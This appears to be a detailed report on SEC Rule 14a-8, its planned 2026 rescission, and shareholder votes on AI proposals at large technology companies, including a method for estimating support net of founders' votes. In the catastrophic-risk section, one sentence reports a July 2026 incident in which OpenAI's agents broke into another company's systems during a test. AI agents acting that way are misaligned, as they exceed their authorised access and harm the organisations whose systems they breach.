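
### The bulletin of February 2025

SEC staff withdrew that guidance on 12 February 2025 in *Staff Legal Bulletin No. 14M* (2025) and would now ask whether an issue was significant to the particular company. In the exchanges Lewis and Foda describe, the company claimed that the issue hardly affected it, the filer replied with evidence from the company's own website and marketing, and the company then had to rebut that evidence. The bank State Street tried to exclude a proposal about its "transition finance" strategy by saying it had no such business, but its own publications promoted one, and the attempt failed.

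Filers at AI developers lost little from this change. Apple's claim that AI is part of nearly everything it sells would now help a filer. Proposals about a small part of a large company, such as one military contract, are easier to exclude. A company may exclude a proposal about a matter that accounts for less than 5% of its assets, earnings and sales, unless the matter is otherwise significant to its business. Under the new bulletin, an ethical objection or the mere possibility of a damaged reputation was no longer enough to make a matter significant.

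The stricter approach to micromanagement was a bigger problem. Staff could now let companies exclude a proposal that sought "a specific method, strategy, timeline, action, or outcome". They let Ford exclude a request for a policy of not interfering with union organising, and let Tesla exclude one for a moratorium on minerals from deep-sea mining. But the chemicals company Linde had to print a proposal asking "whether and how" its lobbying fitted its climate goals.

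Amazon lost a similar argument about AI. In January 2025 it tried to exclude a shareholder proposal requesting a report on how it would meet its climate commitments given the energy demands of AI and data centres (Rinkerman 2025, *AI Proxy Wars*). SEC staff refused to allow this, and shareholders voted on the proposal that spring.

Lewis and Foda complain that companies respond to a general proposal by saying they have already done what the filer wants, and to a specific one by calling it micromanagement. A frontier lab could answer a request for "a report on AI safety" by pointing to its published safety framework. A filer might get past both objections by asking whether and how the board checks that the lab keeps the commitments in its framework.

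Proposals that ask about a board's past decisions are more likely to be excluded. SEC staff let the retailer Tractor Supply exclude a request for a report on the research its board had done before changing its diversity policies. By the same reasoning, a company might exclude a proposal asking how its board approved the release of a particular model. Lewis and Foda think filers can still ask for a summary of how the board oversees an issue.

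### Atkins's argument about Delaware law

In a speech at the University of Delaware on 9 October 2025, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested a way to exclude nearly all shareholder proposals. He began with the provision in Rule 14a-8 that lets companies exclude proposals that are not a "proper subject" for shareholders under state law. He also drew on an article by Kyle Pinder, a Delaware lawyer, who argued that shareholders have no basic right under Delaware law to bring advisory proposals, according to Cooley's *SEC Chairman Suggests Path to Eliminating Most Shareholder Proposals* (2025).

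If Pinder is right, an advisory proposal is a proper subject only where the company's charter or bylaws make it one. A Delaware company whose charter and bylaws don't could therefore get a lawyer's opinion that the proposal is not a proper subject, and leave it off the ballot. Atkins had "high confidence that the SEC staff will honor this position", as quoted in Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Unveils Delaware Law Strategy to 'Depoliticize' Shareholder Meetings*.

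The argument depends on how to interpret Delaware's corporate code, which neither expressly gives shareholders a vote on advisory proposals nor forbids one. A note in Rule 14a-8 also counts against Atkins's position. In it, the SEC wrote that, in its experience, most proposals worded as requests to the board are proper under state law. Filers have relied on that note for decades.

No company had asked staff to endorse the Delaware argument by the time Zepralka and colleagues reviewed the 2026 season. Companies may have doubted that a Delaware judge would agree with it. The argument would not have applied directly to Microsoft, which is incorporated in Washington State.

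### Staff stop answering

On 17 November 2025 SEC staff announced that they would no longer give a view on most requests to exclude proposals. They cited a backlog from that autumn's government shutdown and said that companies already had plenty of guidance. The policy was to last until 30 September 2026, according to Baker Botts' *SEC to Defer to Companies Excluding Most Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposals*. Staff made an exception for the state-law ground, which left Atkins's argument available to any company.

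Companies still had to give the usual 80 days' notice of an exclusion, with reasons. A company that also declared, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion could get a letter in which staff said they would "not object". Staff wrote these letters without checking whether the basis was sound. By the time of Zepralka and colleagues' review, companies had sent about 191 notices, and staff had answered 158 of them with such a letter.

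The law had not changed. Cooley's *Microsoft Excludes Chevedden Proposal on Procedural Grounds Without No-Action Relief* notes that companies had always been free to exclude a proposal without asking SEC staff for a no-action letter. Most had preferred to get one, but Microsoft excluded a proposal without one during the shutdown. Without a letter, a filer who disagreed with the exclusion had to persuade the company or sue.

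On 14 August 2026, SEC staff also stopped issuing "not object" letters and answering requests on the state-law ground. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026) argues that ending the letters matters less than it appears, because they had involved no legal review. Companies that exclude a proposal must still give notice and reasons.

### What happened in the 2026 season

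Submissions fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026. The staff's withdrawal can't explain all of that fall, because environmental proposals had already dropped from 182 in 2024 to 138 in 2025, before it happened. They dropped again to 97 in 2026. AI proposals rose from 18 to 20.

Overall, companies did not exclude far more proposals after SEC staff stopped responding to exclusion requests, although many people had expected them to. Shareholders voted on about 70% of submitted proposals, up from 66% the previous season, and about nine in ten AI proposals have reached a vote since 2024. Atkins said none of the "dire predictions" had come true, according to Law360's *SEC Staff Halt Responses To Proxy Proposal Exclusion Bids*.

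Amazon is the main exception among AI developers. In 2025 it gave notice that it wanted to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed on five, filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon gave notice on seven, and none reached a vote. Glass Lewis thinks the lack of SEC review had a significant effect on Amazon's ballot. The numbers are small, and even if each of the seven had the same one-in-three chance of reaching a vote as in 2025, there would be about a 6% chance that none did. But the explanation is plausible, because SEC staff turned down some of Amazon's requests in 2025 and could not do so in 2026.

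Alphabet gave notice on one proposal each year. Meta gave notice on two in 2025 and none in 2026. Their founders can defeat any proposal in the vote, so these companies have less to gain from a legal fight to keep one off the ballot than Amazon, which has no controlling shareholder.

Six filers went to court over exclusions in 2026, according to Keel and colleagues. A lawsuit costs a filer far more than a letter to SEC staff, and a judge would have to rule within weeks for the proposal to make that year's ballot. Large pension funds can afford to sue, but a congregation of nuns with a few thousand dollars of stock usually cannot. Still, Zepralka and colleagues report that the threat of a suit "loomed large" for many companies as they decided what to do with a proposal.

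### The case for rescinding the rule

The SEC published its plan to rescind Rule 14a-8 on 16 September 2026. It argues first that it never had the authority to make the rule. Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC regulate how companies and others solicit proxies. In the SEC's view, state law determines what shareholders may vote on unless Congress provides otherwise. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, Atkins (2026) said the plan would not abolish shareholder proposals or silence shareholders. States would decide which proposals a company must print, and state courts would settle disputes.

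The SEC also gives policy reasons for rescission, which could support it even if a court rejected the argument about authority. According to the SEC's summary of the plan, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), many of the original justifications for the rule have not held up in practice or carry less weight today. The SEC also objects that the rule makes the agency interpret state law and has kept states and companies from developing their own rules. Atkins argued that easing or tightening the conditions would not help, because SEC officials would still be making judgements that belong to the states. He expects that states will devise sensible rules because they compete to attract companies.

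In the same release, the SEC proposed to change Rule 14a-4(c), on what a company may do with proxies when someone raises a proposal that is not on its voting card. If Rule 14a-8 disappears, filers will have to send out voting cards of their own more often. At present, a filer who gives notice in time and canvasses enough shareholders can stop the company from voting other people's proxies on the proposal. Under the new rule the company could vote those proxies if it:

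- described the proposal briefly in its proxy statement and said how it would vote,
- referred to that description on the voting card, and
- put a box on the card that shareholders could tick to withhold permission.

Suppose holders of 20% of the votes return a filer's card in favour of an AI proposal, and holders of 50% return the company's card, which does not list the proposal. Today the company could not vote that 50% on the proposal, so the count would be 20 to 0 in favour. Under the change, if nobody ticked the box, the company could vote the full 50% against the proposal and defeat it by 50 to 20.

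The present rule can give a filer an artificial victory, and the SEC says the pressure this creates leads companies to list proposals they have no duty to list. But the change would also distort the count, by treating shareholders who never noticed the box as opponents. One box could also cover several proposals, so a shareholder who trusted the board on only some of them could not indicate that. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) discusses two alternatives, reversing the default and requiring a box for each proposal, either of which would give a more accurate count.

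A separate release issued the same day would end notices of exempt solicitation, the public filings in which investors argue for a vote, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). Smaller holders had already lost access to these notices in January 2026, when SEC staff said they would object to any filed voluntarily, because some people had abused the system. Filers could still publish their arguments on their own websites, but other shareholders would no longer find them alongside the company's filings in the SEC's database.

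### The replies

The SEC's authority for the rule depends on whether the rule is about disclosure or voting rights. The original reasoning in the 1940s was about disclosure: a shareholder could propose a motion at the meeting, so shareholders who stayed home needed to know about it before they gave management their votes. On that view, the rule informs people about a right they already have under state law. If Atkins is correct that Delaware shareholders have no right to make advisory proposals, the rule has been creating a right, which is much harder to defend as disclosure.

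Each side has a court decision to cite. In *SEC v. Transamerica* (1947), a federal appeals court enforced an early version of the rule and required a company to put a shareholder's proposals to a vote. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990), another appeals court struck down an SEC rule that protected shareholders' voting rights, holding that Congress had not authorized the SEC to regulate the substance of corporate governance. Since 2024, federal judges have had to interpret statutes without deferring to the agency. If they accepted the SEC's argument, a later chairman could not restore the rule without an act of Congress. A rescission based only on policy would be easier to reverse.

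Opponents also criticize the SEC's economic analysis. The SEC estimates that rescinding the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 a proposal, but McRitchie points out that the agency puts no dollar value on any of the rule's benefits. At $49,000 each, the 20 AI proposals of 2026 cost American companies a total of about $1 million.

As evidence of the benefits, McRitchie cites a study by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who compared corporate governance proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. Passing a proposal raised the share price by about 1.3%. That is good evidence for proposals on subjects such as takeover defences, but weak evidence for AI proposals, because none of those in 2026 came close to passing. The stronger argument for AI proposals is that they can warn a board about a risk cheaply and early. This is plausible, though nobody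 has reliably estimated how much such warnings are worth.

Investors began objecting before the plan was public. As You Sow (2026) condemned it on 1 September, four days after the SEC sent it to the White House for review. Conservative filers, including the National Legal and Policy Center, have also defended the right to file.

### Where the plan stands

The public could comment until 20 November 2026, according to McRitchie, and the SEC could hold a final vote before the 2027 season. It had not announced a vote by early December. Before the plan came out, Zepralka and colleagues thought a new rule was unlikely to take effect in time for that season.

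A shareholder who wants a proposal voted on at Alphabet's 2027 meeting should therefore still file it by 25 December under the existing rule. It is unclear what happens to a proposal that a company has already received if the SEC rescinds the rule before the meeting. McRitchie wants the SEC to let the current rule govern such proposals and to delay any change until states have workable alternatives.

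Experts told Webb and Gambetta (2026, *SEC shareholder proposal changes*) that opponents could sue once the SEC adopts a final rule, and that a court could pause the rule during the lawsuit. Congress could also pass a resolution to cancel the rescission, but the resolution would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

### What would remain without the rule

Without Rule 14a-8, filers would depend on the law of the state where a company is incorporated and on the company's bylaws. At most companies, shareholders could still raise proposals under the bylaws, but they would have to pay to solicit votes. At a company with millions of shareholders, that can cost far more than most advocacy groups can spend on one proposal. Boards can often rewrite the bylaws without a shareholder vote.

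Filers would also lose bargaining power in private negotiations. Companies such as Microsoft have made commitments in exchange for the withdrawal of a proposal, and they would have less reason to do so if they could leave it off the ballot. Shareholders could still vote against directors, but that is a less precise way to object to a company's oversight of AI.

A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies with their headquarters in Texas, or their shares on a Texas exchange, adopt conditions as strict as SpaceX's. They can require a shareholder who makes a proposal to own $1 million or 3% of the voting shares, to have held them for six months, and to solicit holders of 67% of the voting power. SpaceX's bylaws require 3%, a stake too large for every advocacy group and nearly every pension fund.

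While Rule 14a-8 is in force, a SpaceX shareholder can argue that the federal conditions for including a proposal in the company's own voting papers apply whatever the bylaws say. Rescission would remove that argument. Webb and Gambetta report that some investors fear a "race to bottom", in which states attract companies by making it harder to file proposals. Atkins expects competition between states to produce better rules. But boards usually propose a move to another state, and a controlling shareholder can approve it alone, so states seem to have little reason to compete to please outside investors.

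A company can also promise to keep the old system, as Microsoft did in its settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center. That promise should cover Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2027, but filers would need a new one for 2028. The Center submitted similar proposals to Procter & Gamble, before the SEC published its plan, and to the software company Oracle, according to Mr. CorpGov. Shareholders at other companies could propose the same promise while Rule 14a-8 is still in force, though at Alphabet or Meta they would need the founders' votes to win.

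## How investors have voted on AI proposals

No shareholder proposal on AI appears to have passed at a large American company. The closest was at Netflix in June 2024, when a request for a report on the company's use of AI won 43% of the vote. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, where most AI proposals now come to a vote, the highest support for one in 2026 was 18.4%.

### The record since 2023

The first notable vote was at Microsoft in December 2023, when Arjuna Capital's request for a report on misinformation made with generative AI received 21% support. In February 2024, an AFL-CIO proposal at Apple received about 38% of the vote, eight weeks after SEC staff refused to let the company exclude it from the ballot. The AFL-CIO also filed a similar proposal at Netflix.

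The AFL-CIO's proposals at Apple and Netflix were well timed. Hollywood's writers and actors had gone on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and Glass Lewis thinks this is probably why several media companies received AI proposals the next year. The request was also mild, asking only for disclosure, and neither company has a controlling shareholder.

The table lists the main votes on AI and on the data centres and cloud services that support it. Percentages are votes in favour as a share of votes for and against, and those from before 2025 are rounded.

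| Company | Date | Request | Filer | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Dec 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | Arjuna Capital | 21% |
| Apple | Feb 2024 | Report on AI use and ethics | AFL-CIO | 38% |
| Meta | May 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | Arjuna Capital | 17% |
| Netflix | June 2024 | Report on AI use and ethics | AFL-CIO | 43% |
| Alphabet | June 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | Arjuna Capital | 18% |
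| Microsoft | Dec 2024 | Report on outside data used for AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 36% |
| Amazon | May 2025 | Report on outside data used for AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 10.8% |
| Amazon | May 2025 | Report on data centres and climate goals | As You Sow | 20.1% |
| Meta | May 2025 | Report on outside data used for AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 9.9% |
| Alphabet | June 2025 | Report on outside data used for AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.4% |
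| Microsoft | Dec 2025 | Report on human rights due diligence | About 60 investors | over 26% |
| Amazon | May 2026 | Report on data centres and climate goals | As You Sow | 18.4% |
| Meta | May 2026 | Report on outside data used for AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 10.2% |
| Alphabet | June 2026 | Report on outside data used for AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.3% |
| Alphabet | June 2026 | Report on AI misinformation | Vancity | 9.3% |
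| Alphabet | June 2026 | Report on data centres and climate goals | Trillium | 7.4% |
| Alphabet | June 2026 | AI oversight in Audit Committee charter | SHARE | 3.7% |
| Alphabet | June 2026 | Report on water use and AI | Inspire Investing | 1.5% |

Published percentages for the same vote often differ slightly because some include abstentions. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which takes its totals from the company's filing, reports 12.21% support for the outside-data proposal, with 1,511 million votes for, 10,807 million against, and abstentions included in the total. Without abstentions, support was 12.3%, the figure Glass Lewis uses. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which announced the company's results, shows 503.7 million votes for the same request and 4,446.9 million against, or 10.2% support excluding abstentions.

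Shareholders of several other companies also voted on AI in 2026. At IBM, a proposal for a report on AI bias won 2.4% of the vote in April, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026). The report would have covered how IBM removes bias from its models, and also whether adjusting them for fairness makes them less accurate. In June, shareholders of Shopify, the Canadian e-commerce company, rejected SHARE's request for a pledge to respect human rights and follow international standards when using AI. According to McLauchlan's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026), SHARE had expected to lose because Shopify's shares carry unequal votes. The founder, Tobi Lütke, has 40% of the votes through a special founder share and his other stock.

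### The 0.001% vote at Amazon

Glass Lewis reports that a proposal for an AI advisory council at Amazon won 0.001% of the vote in May 2026. Even proposals that nearly every investor dislikes usually win a hundred times that share. At Meta, for example, a proposal for a report on "anti-American discrimination" in the use of work visas won 0.2%.

The 0.001% figure may well be correct, but it doesn't measure what investors thought of the idea. United for Respect (2026), a group that campaigns for retail workers, labelled its text a "floor resolution", which a shareholder raises at the meeting and the company does not print on its voting card. Barchart's *Amazon.com Shareholders Back Board as Jassy Touts AI, AWS Growth* reports that Joan Morris, who works in an Amazon warehouse in Georgia, presented it. By then, nearly all of Amazon's shareholders had voted on a card that did not mention the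 proposal. Shareholders cast roughly 8 billion votes at an Amazon meeting, so 0.001% is about 80,000 shares, presumably those of the few people who voted during the meeting.

Glass Lewis nonetheless cites the result as a sign that investors are reluctant to override boards. Investors may be reluctant, but this vote is not evidence of it. Westcott (2026) more sensibly leaves the proposal out of her table of results in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*.

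Many of Amazon's investors might have supported a more modest proposal on AI oversight, but they didn't get to vote on one. Amazon kept seven proposals off its 2026 ballot, including a new one on responsible AI, Westcott reports. In April, SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, joined Oxfam America and three other groups in asking shareholders to vote out four directors over the exclusions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026). One was the AI researcher Andrew Ng. ISS supported all four, and they won re-election, apparently with 90–94% of the vote.

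### How far support has fallen

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. These averages make the decline look steadier than it was. The number of proposals reached double digits for the first time in 2026.

The average of ten results from 2026 (five at Alphabet, three at Meta and two at Amazon) is the same 7.6%. Without the floor proposal, the average of the other nine is 8.5%.

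Most proposals resubmitted in 2026 won about as much support as before. Support for the outside-data request went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta. By Westcott's count, the proposals on data centres and climate goals averaged 10.9% across the three companies, compared with 10.5% in 2025. The overall average fell mainly because the 2026 ballots included unpopular requests, such as Inspire Investing's proposal on water and SHARE's on the Audit Committee.

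The larger fall, between 2024 and 2025, is harder to check. The misinformation proposals at Alphabet and Meta won 18% and 17% in 2024, and a request for a board committee on AI at Amazon won about 10%. All three are below Glass Lewis's 21.4% average, so it must have included other proposals with more support. Glass Lewis counts proposals related to AI "directly and indirectly", while Boardroom Alpha uses a narrower definition. Boardroom Alpha's list of AI proposals voted on in 2025 has none above the low teens, so it must leave out the data-centre proposal that won 20.1% at Amazon. Part of the apparent fall after 2024 could be due to which proposals Glass Lewis counted.

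The clearest sign of a real fall in support is the misinformation request at Alphabet, which won 18% in 2024 and 9.3% in 2026. The founders' share of the votes hardly changed, so it can't explain the difference. Arjuna's 2024 proposal asked for a report on the risks, while Vancity's 2026 proposal asked for an outside assessment of what more Alphabet could do about them. Vancity's request was slightly more demanding, but probably not enough to halve the vote.

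The National Legal and Policy Center's outside-data proposal won 36% at Microsoft in December 2024 and about 12% at Alphabet six months later. But *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that, without the Class B shares, about 38% of Alphabet's votes supported the request in 2026, so Alphabet's outside shareholders liked it about as much as Microsoft's had. Support was lower at Amazon, at 10.79% in 2025 according to PRI's *Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings at AMAZON.COM, INC*, even though no founder held a majority of the votes there. Alphabet's shareholders may have worried more because the company makes most of its money from advertising based on personal data.

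### Why support fell

Large asset managers began to withdraw support from environmental and social proposals before AI proposals became common. Westcott found that average support for environmental and social proposals fell for four years before levelling off at 10% in 2026. She expects the number of filings to stay low because institutional investors are losing interest and because federal and state officials are hostile to ESG.

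The biggest asset managers cannot account for much of the drop in support for AI proposals after 2024, because they already backed few shareholder proposals of this kind. Vanguard reported that its funds backed none of about 400 environmental and social proposals at American companies in the year to June 2024, and BlackRock reported backing about 4% of those it voted on. AI proposals at Apple and Netflix received high support during that same year. The investors who later turned against AI proposals must mostly have been other institutions, including those that follow a proxy adviser.

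Of the possible explanations for the fall in support, a change in proxy advisers' recommendations best matches the timing. ISS supported 43% of environmental and social proposals in 2024, 10% in 2025 and 13% in 2026, according to Westcott. Support for AI proposals also dropped sharply in 2025 and then held roughly steady, once the change in topics is taken into account. This does not prove that ISS caused the fall, since it may have been following its clients' views.

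Political pressure probably influenced both ISS and the managers, and its effect can't be separated from theirs in the vote totals. As You Sow blames polarisation over ESG and the SEC's February 2025 guidance for a fall in the number of proposals filed. Westcott reports that filers have moved towards private engagement. If filers now settle their strongest cases in private, weaker ones will make up more of the ballot, and average support will fall even if no investor has changed their mind.

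Despite hostility to ESG, some AI proposals have not become partisan. The most popular AI request at Alphabet and Meta in 2026, on outside data, came from a conservative group. ISS backed it at both companies while opposing proposals from left-leaning filers on misinformation and board oversight. Conservative proposals on other subjects usually get very little support, and those on the cost of climate commitments averaged 1.4% of the vote. Westcott thinks the outside-data request did better because mainstream investors share the filer's concern.

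Companies also publish more about AI than they did in 2023, and boards regularly cite this when they oppose a proposal. Alphabet told shareholders that its AI and data governance already provided comprehensive oversight. Yet support for the outside-data request there barely changed between 2025 and 2026, so investors who wanted more information in the first year apparently still wanted it in the second. Better disclosure could have reduced support for the misinformation proposal, as could the end of the 2024 American election, before which many people expected large numbers of convincing fakes.

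Glass Lewis emphasises that investors dislike prescriptive proposals. This explains differences within a season better than it explains the decline in support. In 2024, a proposal for a new board committee on AI received about 10% support at Amazon, while one asking only for a report received 38% at Apple. But most AI proposals in 2026 also asked only for reports, and their support was well below 38% even at Amazon, which has no controlling shareholder.

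The most likely explanation is that institutions and their advisers became less willing to support social proposals of any kind in 2025, and that filers then added some unpopular requests in 2026. There is little evidence that investors became less concerned about AI itself.

### Which requests do best

**Human rights at Microsoft.** The request for a report on how well Microsoft checks for misuse of its technology won over 26% of the vote in December 2025. At the same meeting, over 27% voted for an assessment of data centres in Saudi Arabia and other countries with poor human rights records, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice. Shareholders vote on the first request again on 8 December 2026.

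A similar-sounding proposal at Meta won only 4.2% of the vote in May 2026. Zuckerberg's control explains part of the gap with Microsoft. Corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* excludes his 3.4 billion votes to estimate outside opinion, and on that basis support was about 14%, half of Microsoft's level. Microsoft's filers could point to a specific failure, the review that missed the Israeli military's surveillance data.

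A 2026 vote at Palantir suggests that investors may be more likely to support a proposal when the risk is close to a company's main business. Palantir sells data-analysis and AI software to armed forces, police and immigration agencies. A congregation of Catholic sisters that filed a proposal for a human rights impact assessment says 56% of non-insider investors supported it, though this is not the official result. Palantir's founders control about half the votes, so the proposal would have won at most about 28% overall.

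Shareholders other than the founders supported the request on outside data more than any other AI request at both Alphabet and Meta in 2026. The request is only for a yearly report, which leaves the company free to decide what to do about the risks. Investors can also see the financial risk easily, because copyright owners are already suing AI developers.

The data centre proposal at Amazon received 18.4% support, the highest for any AI-related proposal at Amazon, Alphabet or Meta in 2026. Kelly Poole, who presented it, told the meeting that Amazon's emissions from electricity had risen by nearly 40% between 2022 and 2024. The same request received 7.4% at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta, mostly because of the founders' votes. Without the Class B votes, the Alphabet figure would be about 23%.

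Support for proposals about water has varied widely. At Digital Realty, a data centre owner, NorthStar Asset Management's request for a report on water risks won 22.5% of the vote in 2026, up from 10.4% a year earlier. At Alphabet, Inspire Investing's proposal won 1.5%. NorthStar asked about the risk of shortages, particularly in drought-prone areas. Inspire, a conservative Christian firm, asked Alphabet to explain how its water policies served its duty to maximise shareholder value, and Alphabet responded with a supplement to its proxy statement describing its work on water. Digital Realty also depends on data centres for nearly all its income, so a shortage would hurt it more than it would hurt Alphabet.

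Investors have been less willing to punish directors over data centres. In 2026 the advocacy group Majority Action urged votes against committee chairs at four electricity companies that had weakened their climate plans, in some cases to supply data centres with gas power. The chairs each won between 89% and 98% of the vote.

Proposals about who oversees AI get the least support. SHARE's request to put AI in the Audit Committee's charter won 3.7% of the vote, and Glass Lewis suggests that some investors thought audit committees already had too much to do. Shopify's board called SHARE's proposal there a "solution in search of a problem" and accused SHARE of sending companies the same template regardless of their business. In Canada, the investor group MÉDAC asked 14 companies to sign the federal government's voluntary AI code. Shareholders rejected the proposal at nine of them, but MÉDAC withdrew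 it at others, including Power Corporation, after talks.

A filer who wants votes should therefore ask for information about a problem that has already harmed the company, or clearly could, and let the board decide how to fix it. The Microsoft and outside-data proposals both did this.

### Which proposals can return

Even the most popular AI requests may soon disappear from some ballots. Alphabet and Meta shareholders have voted twice on the outside data request, so it needed 15% in 2026 to qualify for resubmission. It won 12.3% at Alphabet and 10.2% at Meta, so both companies can exclude it in 2027. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that the proposal is safe from exclusion, but it wrongly applies the 15% threshold after three years rather than after two votes. Alphabet can also exclude the climate request. At Amazon, that request cleared 15% and can return, though it would need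 25% to return after a third vote.

Companies don't have to exclude proposals even when they have the right to, and Alphabet and Meta have tried to exclude few in recent years. A filer can also start again by changing the subject enough, but rewording the same request would not be enough.

### Catastrophic risk

Shareholders do not appear to have voted on any proposal about catastrophic risk from AI, loss of control over a model or dangerous capabilities by early December 2026. Boardroom Alpha describes eight AI proposals on the 2026 ballots of Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart. They deal with board oversight, training data, misinformation, water, chatbot privacy, bias and jobs. Some are worded broadly enough to include a disaster. The proposal on outside data, for example, mentions risks to "public welfare", but only those that come from using data improperly.

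So no past result shows how investors would vote. Among companies that train frontier models, the closest is the 3.7% for SHARE's proposal. It is a poor guide because SHARE's text was about human rights, and investors who cared about AI oversight could still object to assigning it to the Audit Committee. The results for reports on training data and human rights suggest that a well-drafted request for information could win more support. But those filers could cite lawsuits and a documented case of misuse, whereas a filer worried about losing control of a future model would have to rely more on forecasts, or on incidents such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

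Microsoft or Amazon would be a better place than Alphabet to first try a proposal on how the board oversees catastrophic risk. A proposal on a new subject needs 5% of the vote to be resubmitted. With Alphabet's founders opposed, reaching that threshold takes about 15% of the outside vote, and SHARE's proposal won less than 12%. Alphabet could also argue that the new proposal covers substantially the same subject as SHARE's, and exclude it before a vote.

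## How to judge whether a defeated proposal had an effect

In June 2026, a request for a report on the outside data used to train AI won 12% of the vote at Alphabet. Six months earlier, a request for a report on human rights checks had won 26% at Microsoft. Readers can work out from published figures that the Alphabet request was probably the more popular of the two among investors other than the founders. It is much harder to tell whether a board later acted because of a defeated proposal, since journalists, staff and regulators were often pressing for the same thing.

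### Working out unaffiliated support

The calculation needs three numbers:

- *s*, the proportion of the votes for and against that were in favour,
- *T*, the votes for and against as a share of all the voting power at the company, and
- *C*, the controlling shareholder's share of all the voting power.

If the controlling shareholder votes against a proposal, every vote in favour comes from someone else. Those votes amount to *s* × *T* of all voting power, while everyone else together cast *T* − *C*. So:

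unaffiliated support = (*s* × *T*) ÷ (*T* − *C*)

For example, the 2026 proposal for one vote per share at Alphabet won 31.2% of the votes cast. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gives 3,847 million votes for and 8,503 million against, out of a possible 14,181 million, so *T* is 87.1%. Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 52.7% of the voting power, so unaffiliated support was 0.312 × 87.1 ÷ (87.1 − 52.7), or about 79%.

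Using Alphabet's published turnout of 91.3% for *T* gives 74%, which is too low because the published figure includes 580 million "broker non-votes". These are shares whose owners sent their brokers no voting instructions. Brokers may vote such shares on routine matters, such as the choice of auditor, but not on shareholder proposals. The shares therefore count as present at the meeting even though nobody voted them on the proposal.

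The table shows how much the choice of method matters.

| Proposal in 2026 | Official result | Using published turnout | Using votes cast on the proposal | Removing all Class B votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.2% | 74% | 79% | 96% |
| Alphabet: AI oversight in Audit Committee charter | 3.7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Alphabet: report on outside data | 12.3% | 29% | 31% | 38% |
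| Meta: report on outside data | 10.2% | 30% | 33% | 33% |

For the Meta proposal, *T* was 88.1% and Mark Zuckerberg's share was 60.8%. The last two columns match for Meta because he holds almost all the Class B shares. At Alphabet, people other than the founders hold Class B shares with about 6% of the votes. Some are directors or executives, and the rest may be early investors or former staff. Nobody outside the company knows how they voted, so the true figure for outside shareholders is probably between those in the last two columns.

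This uncertainty can change the conclusion. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* found that most outside shareholders opposed the company's executive pay, with only 40.7% in favour once all Class B votes were removed. Removing only the founders' votes puts support at 52%. (On an item the founders support, their votes come off the total in favour.)

The formula also depends on the founders having voted all their shares and followed the board's recommendation, which is very likely. It leaves out abstentions, but counting them as votes against, as Alphabet does, lowers the table's estimates by less than one percentage point. A company could remove most of the guesswork by publishing results for each share class. A proposal for Meta to do so from 2027, listed on ICCR's website, won 20% of the vote in May 2026. Corpgov calculates that it won 65% excluding Zuckerberg's votes.

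At Microsoft *C* is close to zero, so the official result needs no such correction. Microsoft (2025) reported 26.3% support for the human rights request and 13.4% for the request on outside data. Support for the outside-data request had been 36% a year earlier, a drop so steep that a few large institutions or a proxy adviser probably changed position. Officially, this request did better at Microsoft than at Alphabet or Meta, but among outside shareholders it had more than twice as much support at Alphabet and Meta as at Microsoft.

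Even Microsoft's figures omit many owners. Broker non-votes made up 18% of the shares represented at its meeting and about 11% at Alphabet's. Many of these shares probably belonged to individual investors, so the result does not measure those investors' views on AI.

### What studies of board responses have found

Most research on how boards respond covers proposals that won a majority. *Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders* (Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben, 2010) examined governance proposals that passed between 1997 and 2004. The proportion that boards carried out almost doubled over the period. Boards were more likely to act when the vote was higher and the filer more influential. Directors who carried out a proposal were also about a fifth less likely to lose their seats. This gives directors a reason to listen, although those who listen to shareholders may be safer for other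 reasons.

In *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (2015), Flammer compared social and environmental proposals that barely passed with ones that barely failed, as Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe did for governance proposals. Passing raised the share price by 0.92% on the day of the vote. It also made the company about 50 percentage points more likely to carry out the proposal, so she estimated that carrying one out raised the share price by 1.77%.

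*How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (Bach and Metzger, 2019) casts doubt on comparisons between companies where proposals narrowly passed and companies where they narrowly failed. It found that management wins more of the closest votes than expected by chance, perhaps because managers can see early vote counts and lobby investors before the meeting. If so, companies on either side of 50% may be less alike than they need to be for a fair comparison.

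A study of climate disclosure is more relevant to AI proposals, because its findings didn't depend on proposals passing. In *Shareholder Activism and Firms' Voluntary Disclosure of Climate Change Risks*, Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021) found that S&P 500 companies that received environmental proposals went on to disclose more about their climate risks, especially when institutional investors filed the proposals. This supports the idea that a defeated request for a report can still lead to one. But filers choose companies already under scrutiny, and that scrutiny may explain part of the increase in disclosure.

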